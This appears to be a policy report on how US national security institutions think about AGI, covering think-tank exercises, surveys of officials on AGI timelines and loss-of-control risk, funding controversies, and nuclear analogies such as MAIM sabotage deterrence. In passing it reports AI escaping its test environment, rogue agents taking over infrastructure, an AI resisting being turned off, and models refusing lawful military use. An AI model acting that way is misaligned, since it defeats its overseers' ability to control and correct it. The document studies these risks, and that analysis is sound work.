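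The fourth problem is an AI independent enough to count as an actor in world affairs. Mitre imagined one with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box", pursue aims its designers never intended and resist being turned off. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment.

Finally, the pursuit of AGI could cause instability, because a government that fears losing the race might attack first. This could happen even if nobody has built AGI. A false announcement of AI that can do the work of a million programmers might be enough, if a rival believed it.

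Mitre offered the list as a rubric for judging whether the next defense strategy had taken AGI into account. It doesn't rank the problems or give probabilities, but it puts the prize hawks seek, the dangers of misuse and loss of control, and the fear of racing together, which makes the conflicts among them easier to see. That June, Mitre told military analysts that progress on one problem may undermine progress on another, according to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

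Suppose, in the example of the million programmers, that the government gives American and allied companies exclusive access to the model for three months so that they can repair their software. The model finds 10,000 serious flaws in programs used around the world, and the companies fix 8,000 of them. When the model goes on sale, criminals have 2,000 flaws to exploit instead of 10,000. But for those three months the United States also knows about thousands of holes in Chinese networks that Beijing doesn't know about, and Beijing can't tell whether the Americans are making repairs or preparing an attack. Sharing the list of flaws with China would ease its fear of an attack, but it would also give away information that could be used to carry one out.

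The other choices have similar defects. If the company sells the model immediately, businesses can use it and defenders can start patching, but anyone who wants to write malware can use it too, and there are more copies to lose control of. If the government locks the model in a secret laboratory, it keeps the model from criminals but also from most of the economy, and the secrecy will alarm rivals. Testing the model's safety for a year lowers the risk of losing control of it but gives a close competitor time to catch up.

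At the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), Senator Mike Rounds said that the United States couldn't slow down without being overtaken, and asked how it could keep the dangers in mind. Mitre agreed that the country should stay ahead. He recommended that officials learn what the technology can do, experiment with military uses and plan for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. The experiments would include a search for "potential pathways to wonder weapon", which a rival that feared a first strike would find very alarming.

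### What crisis exercises have found

RAND also rehearses such crises. It has run "hundreds" of simulations, according to *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, its web page about the group responsible. Usually, ten to sixteen people play the president's senior national security advisers for two hours, without preparation. They hear a briefing and discuss what to recommend, then discuss it again after the crisis changes. Notetakers record what the players argued about and what they wished the government had ready.

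Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four sessions of a game, which began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack by unknown attackers has hijacked vehicles, drones, robots and utilities, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

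The players found that the most effective responses ruled each other out. They wanted to move quickly to preempt China around Taiwan if it was responsible, but they needed China's help within days to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. So they looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centers and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They doubted that the government could shut down machines on a large scale, and they didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first.

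A different scenario starts with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it already has AGI and asks for the government's support. After six sessions, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that the players' advice depended heavily on whether they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead. Players who believed this wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. As Jervis would have expected, the players disagreed even though they had all heard the same briefing.

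The largest published series of games covers ten sessions and 119 participants, who faced a simulated pandemic after the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet members in a crisis. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. Just as the officials were working out how to pressure the company, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone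 could download. The officials lost time debating whether they were in a national crisis, and afterward they wanted to agree on thresholds in advance.

Some of these findings reflect the design of the scenarios more than the state of the government. Players asked for better ways to identify attackers after the designers hid the attacker's identity, and for disease surveillance after the designers released a virus. The players also weren't a cross-section of officials. Of the 50 people in the four rogue-AI sessions, 33 were analysts from RAND and similar organizations, and 11 of the 17 current or former officials were in a single session. It is harder to dismiss the finding that players couldn't judge what an AI system could do without relying on the companies, because it came up in the cyberattack, the AGI race and the European crisis. RAND helped to design all three, but nothing in the China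 scenario, at least, required its players to raise the issue.

### Defining AI by what it lets people do

Players in the China scenario also disagreed about how much time they had to act, partly because they meant different things by AGI. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research discussed that difficulty at a workshop in the US Capitol. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster took part.

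The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants argued officials should define advanced AI by its strategic capabilities instead of its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A high score on a law school entrance exam doesn't help a general decide whether a rival can design weapons faster. One speaker described AGI as millions of programmers whose number depends "solely" on computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments permanently unsure what is true, and a third of a system able to "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research. The federation suggested that agencies watch for systems that can do much of the work in research and development, operate alone for long periods or contribute meaningfully to military decisions.

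The description of AGI as programmers is the most useful of these because it gives officials something to count. If only computing power limits the number of programmers, then a rival's supply of chips determines the most it can have. The other thresholds still need tests, and somebody has to decide how much research counts as "much" and what "meaningfully" means. The result will be another benchmark, though a more relevant one. Dan Tadross of Scale AI had told Rounds's subcommittee that models "essentially cheat" on existing benchmarks because they have already seen the questions, and that his company builds new tests and keeps them out of the models' training data. His company sells services to the Pentagon, but the problem he described is real.

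The workshop was not a neutral sample of opinion, because the Future of Life Institute helped organize and fund it, and the institute's head, Tegmark, had called the AGI race a suicide race. Participants also spoke on condition of anonymity, so readers can't tell which definitions came from officials and which from campaigners.

### How the research reaches officials

Traditionally, an agency pays for a study because it has a question, as the Pentagon does with RAND's National Security Research Division. But RAND's AGI center starts its own projects and funds them from gifts and operating income, so it also has to find readers for them.

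Testimony reaches a few policymakers. Rounds and Jacky Rosen were the only senators present when Mitre testified, and the other two witnesses worked for companies that sell AI to governments. An exercise reaches even fewer people, but it holds an official's attention for two hours, which few research papers do.

Personal connections probably help more. According to a Berkman Klein Center event page, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre spent over a decade at the Pentagon and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. Jeff Alstott, who founded RAND's center on technology and security policy, had worked at the White House and for an intelligence research agency. People also move from research centers into government. Matheny founded Georgetown's CSET and Buchanan worked there before both joined the Biden White House.

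MITRE (no connection with Jim Mitre) and IDA depend more on government sponsors than RAND's AGI center does, and they focus more on equipment. MITRE's engineers help agencies design and buy systems, and they keep a public catalog of attacks on AI. IDA does much of the analysis behind the Pentagon's weapons testing. CSET began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. It is best known for data on chips and talent and for translations of Chinese documents, so it has been more useful for understanding China's current activities than the possible effects of AGI.

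The Center for a New American Security is an independent think tank whose supporters include governments, companies and foundations, and its writers disagree in public. Thirteen months after the commentary telling Washington to stop obsessing over AGI, it published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which assumes that AGI is imminent or already here and examines what would follow for the United States and China. The paper lists five ways in which AGI could change their relative power: economic growth, control of information, new military abilities, loss of control and political upheaval. Unlike Mitre's list, it has no separate category for terrorists. Its main conclusion is that AGI wouldn't automatically make a state more powerful, because the state would still have to find valuable uses for it at a bearable cost.

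CNAS's policy advice illustrates the trade-offs of preparing for several futures. CNAS wants the United States to open a diplomatic channel with China and put AGI on the agenda. It also wants the United States to run an exercise on how to stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each measure makes sense for a different future, but pursuing all of them would give Chinese diplomats reason to wonder which future the United States expects.

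### The dispute over philanthropic money

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. There were more than a dozen, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune. In December, Politico reported on RAND, which had played a key part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirements for companies, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15 million that year, Liberty Nation noted. DFD's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reported that some RAND employees feared the think tank was becoming a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to the existential risks of AI.

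Critics objected to RAND's influence and to a conflict of interest, not to its giving advice. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) has published a letter that Matheny received in September 2024 complaining of RAND's "outsized role". Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in the fellowships, since the fellows could end up writing rules for an industry with ties to their funders.

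RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to do research and share it. The Horizon Institute said that its fellowships don't serve particular policy goals and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Buchanan, whose White House appointment later drew similar criticism, said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Open Philanthropy was one of several patrons. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave substantial support to another group of congressional AI fellows, according to a news report quoted on the forum belfry.rip.

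RAND says that its donors have no influence over its findings. That may be true, but a donor who pays for a center on AGI still influences what RAND studies. An institution with plenty of money for AGI research will publish a lot of it, however honest the researchers are, and officials may take the volume as a sign of the subject's importance. But RAND's 2024 catastrophic risk assessment was quite dismissive of an AI takeover, even though it came out the year after the $15 million gift. Because the government commissioned that study, it is limited evidence about donors' influence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors had captured the whole institution.

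Officials who already shared Open Philanthropy's priorities would naturally have asked like-minded experts for help, so the executive order's resemblance to those priorities doesn't show undue influence. Better evidence would be a draft that passed from the donor through RAND to the White House without officials knowing where it came from, or a study that RAND changed or shelved because a donor disliked it. Another example would be a fellow who worked on a bill without telling the senator that the fellow's funder was lobbying for it. It would also help to know how often officials rejected RAND's suggestions.

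### Whether planning for everything commits anyone to anything

One RAND report on AGI describes eight futures, with names such as "Cold War 2" and "The Corked Bottle", according to a RAND newsletter. An agency that divided forty planners equally among them would have five people on each. It could also spend years preparing for every future without deciding whether to race or hold back.

Some of the research is open to this objection. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people will benefit from AI only if they retain meaningful agency and the world's powers remain reasonably stable. Hawks and their critics could both accept that and still disagree about everything else. When Rosen asked Mitre how to design guardrails, he talked about measuring the risks and left the question of regulation to the government. That is proper for an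 adviser, but it leaves the hardest decision to officials who had hoped for help with it.

Planners can answer that a good plan commits a government to act if certain conditions are met. It could specify, for example, which cyber test results would trigger a response, which office would act and how many hours it would have. The European officials wanted something like this when they asked for agreed thresholds. Congress has made a start by ordering the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee.

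In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that the country can withstand whatever happens. They advise against trying to win the race to build AGI or to slow it down. Choosing this strategy still means taking a side, because someone who believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest would see it as a decision to risk losing.

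The objection is strongest for decisions that no-regret measures don't cover. Better cyberdefenses are worth having in nearly any future, but they don't settle what a president should do with a million programmers. Deciding now who would get them first, and whether to tell Beijing, would be a commitment that officials might well regret.

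## How soon and how dangerous: what surveys of professionals show

Officials would have to carry out any plan for AGI, so it matters when they expect it to arrive and how dangerous they think it is. Researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists about this, but rarely people who work in national security. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) did so in 2026, in the most detailed survey of this group so far.

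Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15. Of the respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of that group had worked at the Pentagon, and about a third each at the State Department and in the president's executive office. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. The researchers offered each respondent $150 to answer more than 70 questions, and 16 did so in an interview. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped with the questions and the analysis.

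### When they expect AGI

The survey described an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a system had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The median 50 percent date, or best guess, was 2032, and the median 90 percent date was 2040. Four in five respondents gave a best guess of 2035 or earlier.

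The median estimate for superintelligence was 2038. Twenty respondents said that AGI would never lead to superintelligence. If the median excludes them, including them would move it later.

Seventeen people gave dates that contradicted each other, such as a 90 percent date that came before their 50 percent date. Two more apparently filled in the boxes backward. Their best guesses may still be reasonable. But about one respondent in six had trouble expressing uncertainty this way, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a year or two.

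A broader group was less confident. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) reports that 58 percent of 447 strategists and foresight specialists expected AGI, similarly defined, by 2036. The respondents came from 72 countries, and about half were American. IST's respondents worked more closely with AI, but they also answered about half a year later, and some said their own timelines had shortened within months. The two surveys don't show how much of the gap is due to the different respondents and how much to the different dates.

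AI researchers' forecasts vary even more with the definition. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, fifteen years after IST's median. But that standard includes physical work, and the forecast is three years old. Its date was also thirteen years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022.

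Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think their dates are close to those of professional forecasters. One of their two sources is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about a "weakly general" system, which only has to pass a few tests, such as the mathematics section of a college entrance exam and a 1980s video game. The other is a model from Kokotajlo's group, which tends to expect fast progress. Forecasters who name similar years may therefore be predicting quite different systems. Still, 2032 is not an extreme guess given what the models of 2026 can do.

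Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and 39 percent were skeptical. This split complicates plans for governments to agree on thresholds in advance, because those plans only work if someone notices when AI has crossed a threshold.

### Losing control and mass death

Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, and they clustered toward the two ends, so the median is a poor guide to what any one person thought.

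The Institute for Security and Technology's publicity misstated this result. A median of 33 percent means that at least half of respondents thought it less likely than not that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), treated the median as a share of respondents, stating that "33% expected that scenario to occur". According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen.

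Respondents gave much lower odds of a catastrophe, which the survey defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Twenty-six percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 40 percent put it at 5 percent or more. Most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

These answers are compatible, because AI could escape control without killing anyone. A group of agents might run on stolen computers for a month, do some damage and then break down. Someone who gives a 33 percent chance of lost control by 2036 and a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2050 must think that at least ten out of eleven losses of control would stop short of 10 million deaths. The share would be even higher if terrorists or armies caused some of the catastrophes with AI that obeyed them.

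Some of the spread in the answers about control may come from how respondents read the question. In their main text, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe AI operating "outside human control", while the press release adds "with no way to regain it". Two respondents who expected the same events might answer 75 percent and 15 percent if the first counted any serious escape and the second counted only a permanent one. The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report also differ on whether a loss of control must be permanent to count.

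The answer format may also have mattered. Respondents apparently typed in a number for the question about control but chose from ranges for the one about catastrophe, and ranges that start below 1 percent make small answers look normal.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows that forecasts depend strongly on how the event is defined. Its panel of AI experts made forecasts in May and June, while IST's survey was open.

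| Event | Deadline | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | National security professionals (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Median 33 percent |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median 62 percent |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people | Before 2050 | National security professionals (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 26 percent of them gave 10 percent or more |
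| AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2050 | AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median 1 percent if AI progress is slow, 5 percent if it is rapid |

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about eighty times IST's threshold. Headlines could accurately report that the same panel of experts sees either a 62 percent or a 1 percent chance of an AI disaster.

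### The 61 percent

IST's press release begins with a different result: a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of AI leadership. IST asked respondents how large a chance of catastrophe a country should accept for the wealth and power that leading in AI might bring. IST took the idea from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name one.

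Only 56 of the 111 people who took the survey gave concrete answers about both the risk and the limit. Based on the percentages, about 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it in a lower one. The 34 or so who put the risk in the same range or a higher one are 61 percent of the 56 but only 31 percent of the 111.

The views of the other 55 are unknown, so the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 31 percent, if all of them thought the risk was below their limit, to 80 percent, if none did. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so the true share could be below half.

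Some of the nine people in the middle may have been under their limit. If one of the ranges runs from 1 percent to just under 5 percent, someone who thought the risk was 2 percent and would accept 4 percent would still count as "at or above" the limit. Without the nine, fewer than half of the 56 people willing to put numbers on both clearly thought the risk exceeded what they would accept. About 25 were over their limit and 22 were under it.

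Officials who consider the risk unacceptably high may still want the United States to keep its lead. An official might put the risk at 8 percent if the United States leads and 10 percent if China does, but consider only 5 percent acceptable. IST would count this official among those who find the risk too high, even though he or she would still want the United States to lead. To find out how many officials would give up some of the lead for safety, IST would have had to ask how they think doing so would change the risk.

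### Speed, safety and red lines

When the survey asked directly about speed and safety, 38 percent of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. In their foreword, Shanahan and Reiner describe this as a tilt toward caution, but the difference between the safety and speed groups is about three or four people. Strong views favored safety more clearly, with 12 percent strongly prioritizing safety and only 2 percent strongly prioritizing speed.

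Respondents were wary of the kind of system the AGI race is meant to produce. Only 10 percent wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Each of the other combinations, which were narrower or less autonomous, drew 22 to 28 percent.

They also said which uses of AI should be off-limits:

- 96 percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons
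- 89 percent opposed autonomous AI control of nuclear command and communications
- 70 percent opposed letting AI start military actions that could lead to escalation between states
- 67 percent opposed autonomous cyber operations
- 56 percent opposed lethal autonomy without human authorization
- 52 percent opposed AI in mass surveillance

The near-unanimity about nuclear weapons is less informative than it looks, because the United States had already committed to keeping a human in the loop. Support was weakest for red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance, the two uses over which the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed, and on these the professionals were nearly as divided as the government and the company.

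A minority rejected talk of AGI altogether. One thought the military could improve its AI "independent of any judgment about likelihood of AGI/ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), much as CNAS had argued in 2025. Others complained that officials lacked technical expertise and moved too slowly.

### Who did not answer

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge as their main limitation that the sample doesn't represent national security officials as a whole, because they recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Eighty-five percent of respondents worked on AI's risks or opportunities as part of their jobs. Officials whose work had little to do with AI, such as an admiral who runs a shipyard or a diplomat who handles fishing disputes, were unlikely to be invited.

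Even among those invited, people who cared most about AI were probably the most likely to complete a survey that took up to 50 minutes. If only half of the 239 who didn't complete it expected AGI by 2035, the share for all 350 invitees would fall from 80 percent to about 60, close to the Atlantic Council's figure.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, paid for the work. It also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Nothing suggests that the institute altered any answers, and some results, such as the low odds of extinction, don't help its cause. It more likely influenced which questions IST asked and which answers IST advertised. A funder that wanted faster adoption might have asked how many casualties officials would accept from using AI too slowly.

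The timing probably affected the results too. The survey opened soon after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure that the recent incidents would have influenced the results. They would also have exposed the ambiguity in the control question. On the loosest reading, AI has now operated outside human control, so the right answer would be 100 percent, but on the strictest reading it has not done so.

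### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank and membership organization, ran its own survey from April 30 to June 16. It received 362 responses, 237 of them complete, mostly from its members. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that only 12 percent of those who named their sector worked for a national government. The questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, has no question about when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is, so the results cannot confirm or contradict IST's figures on either.

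The responses are more relevant to whether one country could keep AGI to itself. Respondents used a slider to show how many actors they expected to be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six percent leaned toward two or three and 54 percent toward dozens, with few near the middle. If the majority is right, the first country to reach AGI is unlikely to be the only one with it for long.

That narrow majority depends on age. Only 32 percent of respondents aged 65 or older expected AI to stay concentrated, and they made up 41 percent of those who gave their age. Among those aged 35 to 64, the figure works out to 57 percent. Most serving officials are under 65, so they may well expect AI to stay concentrated, contrary to CFR's headline.

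The experts largely agreed on governance. More than 80 percent expected international rules on AI to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5 percent thought domestic institutions would keep up with the technology. But here, too, the publicity overstated the results. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that more than 70 percent considered a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change". The survey had asked how an accident would affect governance if one happened, not how likely an accident was to be the trigger.

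### Officers, legislators and their staff

Studies of military officers have mostly asked when they would trust AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, a group from which the armed forces draw their future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, such as the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed, to estimate how much each affected trust.

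On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust in AI averaged 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths had a much larger effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest. Officers also trusted AI more when it was regulated internationally. The experiment took place three years ago and concerned specific military systems, so it can't show what these officers think about AGI.

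The evidence on younger soldiers is encouraging. Defense One (2026) reported that West Point cadets were less than half as likely as the general public to trust a mistaken chatbot. The cadets had just spent an academic year with a special focus on humans and machines, which other units may not get.

*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in January, is the closest thing to a census of Congress. It used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. Awareness of AGI was not widespread and did not split along party lines, and the first model found no substantial statements about AI for 151 members. The author warned that the scoring was subjective and that AI had written much of the code. A bigger problem is that politicians' public statements are a poor measure of their beliefs. A senator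 may privately expect AGI by 2030 but see no votes in saying so, or may mention it in every speech only because a staff member suggested it.

Polls of congressional staff are about legislation. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) found that 57 percent of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) found that only 11 percent thought this Congress was likely to pass a federal framework. Neither answer shows when, or whether, an aide expects superintelligence.

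Lawmakers' fears are also more varied than headlines suggest. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an April news story posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, has "destruction" in its full headline. But one member at the meeting worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about AI refusing on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force.

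### A better study

None of these surveys drew a random sample of American officials, so they can't show what share of officials expect AGI soon. A better survey would start from a list of positions, such as every deputy assistant secretary, senior intelligence analyst, general officer and committee staff director, and pick people at random from those who hold them, whether or not they work on AI. About 400 responses would give a margin of error of around five points, as long as the people who declined weren't too different from those who answered.

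Getting that many is difficult but probably not impossible. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said her organization found this community very hard to reach. However, *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the research firm Penta Group got answers from 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff about their use of AI. Officials might be less willing to answer 70 questions about catastrophe, so the survey should be short.

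The questions should describe events that an outsider could check. "Outside human control" could become "AI agents keep running for 30 days on computers their developer doesn't control, despite attempts to stop them". Researchers could ask separately about 50 deaths, 10 million deaths and the death of a tenth of humanity. They could have a random half of respondents choose from ranges and the other half type a number into a blank box, to see how much the format changes the answers. They should also ask respondents to estimate the risk under different policies, so that someone who fears AI but fears losing to China more doesn't appear to favor slowing down.

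Asking the same people again every six months would help. If their estimates rose after the July break-in, researchers would know that people had changed their minds, not that a different group had answered. Some questions should be about the coming year, such as whether a model will pass a particular cyber test, so that researchers can see whose forecasts come true and give those people's longer-range forecasts more weight.

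Researchers could use Lushenko's method to study decisions. They could show officials a series of imaginary AGI programs that vary in cost, safety testing, secrecy and lead over China, and ask which ones they would fund. If an official estimates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe but always funds the fastest program, those choices are better evidence of future policy than the estimate.

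## Whether AGI resembles nuclear weapons

People in national security often compare AI to nuclear weapons and other Cold War technology. Shanahan and Reiner chose a Manhattan Project physicist as their model for weighing the risks of AI. The US-China commission asked for a second Manhattan Project, commentators called DeepSeek's model another Sputnik, and strategists have tried to design a version of nuclear deterrence for AI.

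The habit of comparing AGI to nuclear weapons is understandable, because the atomic bomb is the best-known case of a scientific discovery that changed the balance of power within a few years, and many strategists have spent their careers studying it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the comparison imperfect but argues that nuclear strategy is the richest body of strategic thought on mutual vulnerability and escalation. But the comparison implies different things about AI depending on which part of nuclear history officials draw on.

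### How a comparison can settle a decision

*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Khong argued that leaders used historical analogies to judge what kind of situation they faced, how much was at stake, what to do, whether it would work, whether it was right and what might go wrong. Many of Lyndon Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam to Korea, where American troops had stopped a communist invasion. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Vietnam had no stable government and was fighting an insurgency as well as an outside enemy, but the others kept relying on the comparison. Khong concluded that people tend to choose an analogy for its superficial similarities and keep it after they learn of the differences.

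Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, described a similar mistake in *Thinking in Time* (1986). In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Fearing a repeat, officials worked to prevent one, and President Gerald Ford called for vaccinating the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, a few of them developed a rare paralysis, and the pandemic never came. Neustadt and May complained that the memory of 1918 had kept officials from asking ordinary questions, such as how likely a pandemic was and whether the government could make the vaccine and then wait, though they didn't blame the officials for worrying. They advised officials to list similarities and differences before discussing options, and to ask what new facts would change their minds.

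Officials who call for an AGI Manhattan Project assume that AGI is a weapon, that somebody will get it first, and that government money will bring it sooner. Those who call for nuclear-style arms control assume that AGI will involve something inspectors can count. Neither group has to argue for its assumptions, because the history of nuclear weapons seems to support them.

### The Manhattan Project and Sputnik

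The US government built the atomic bomb in about three years for roughly $2 billion. It could do so partly because it controlled the uranium and employed the physicists, and partly because the physicists knew from theory that a large enough mass of the right material would explode. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how much computing power AGI would require, and private companies employ most of the scientists and own most of the machines.

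People who cite the Manhattan Project as a reason to race China usually leave out Germany. American leaders hurried because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, their own intelligence mission in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when he learned this. His colleagues had other reasons to stay, including the war with Japan, but a project that begins as a race can evidently continue after the rival is no longer a threat.

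Officials can cite Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, as an example of a rival's success rousing a country to act. Americans concluded that they were falling behind, and Congress soon created NASA and put a great deal of money into science education. Much of this was worthwhile. But the alarm also contributed to the false belief in a "missile gap", even though secret aerial photographs gave President Dwight Eisenhower reason to doubt that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. The comparison therefore depends on the assumption that a rival's visible success reveals its overall position. A good Chinese model might show that China is ahead, that it is catching up, or only that one company has found a cheaper method.

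### Deterrence by sabotage

The most developed nuclear comparison concerns deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, opposed an AGI Manhattan Project mainly because they thought rivals would not wait quietly for it to finish. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI takes over AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". A lead of a few months could then become an enormous lead in ability.
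2. The leading country either keeps control of the resulting superintelligence, and can perhaps disarm its rivals' nuclear forces, or loses control of it. Rivals are in mortal danger both ways.
3. Rivals can't rely on promises, so they sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert tampering and move up to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally attacks on other targets.
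4. Each government foresees this and holds back from a bid for sole control. Both then have a reason to accept inspections.

They named the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without the other destroying it in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense of MAIM, argues that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, laboratories have lax security and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

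Critics first attacked the name MAIM for its parallel with MAD. In MAD, each side kept forces that could survive an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the parallel was only "pedagogical" and that the better precedent is American action against Iran's nuclear program.

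That answer supports their reasoning but makes the precedent less encouraging. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. When China was close to its first bomb in 1964, Johnson's advisers considered attacking its nuclear facilities and decided against it, although the United States was far stronger. An attack on American or Chinese data centers today would be an attack on a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might judge even digital sabotage too dangerous.

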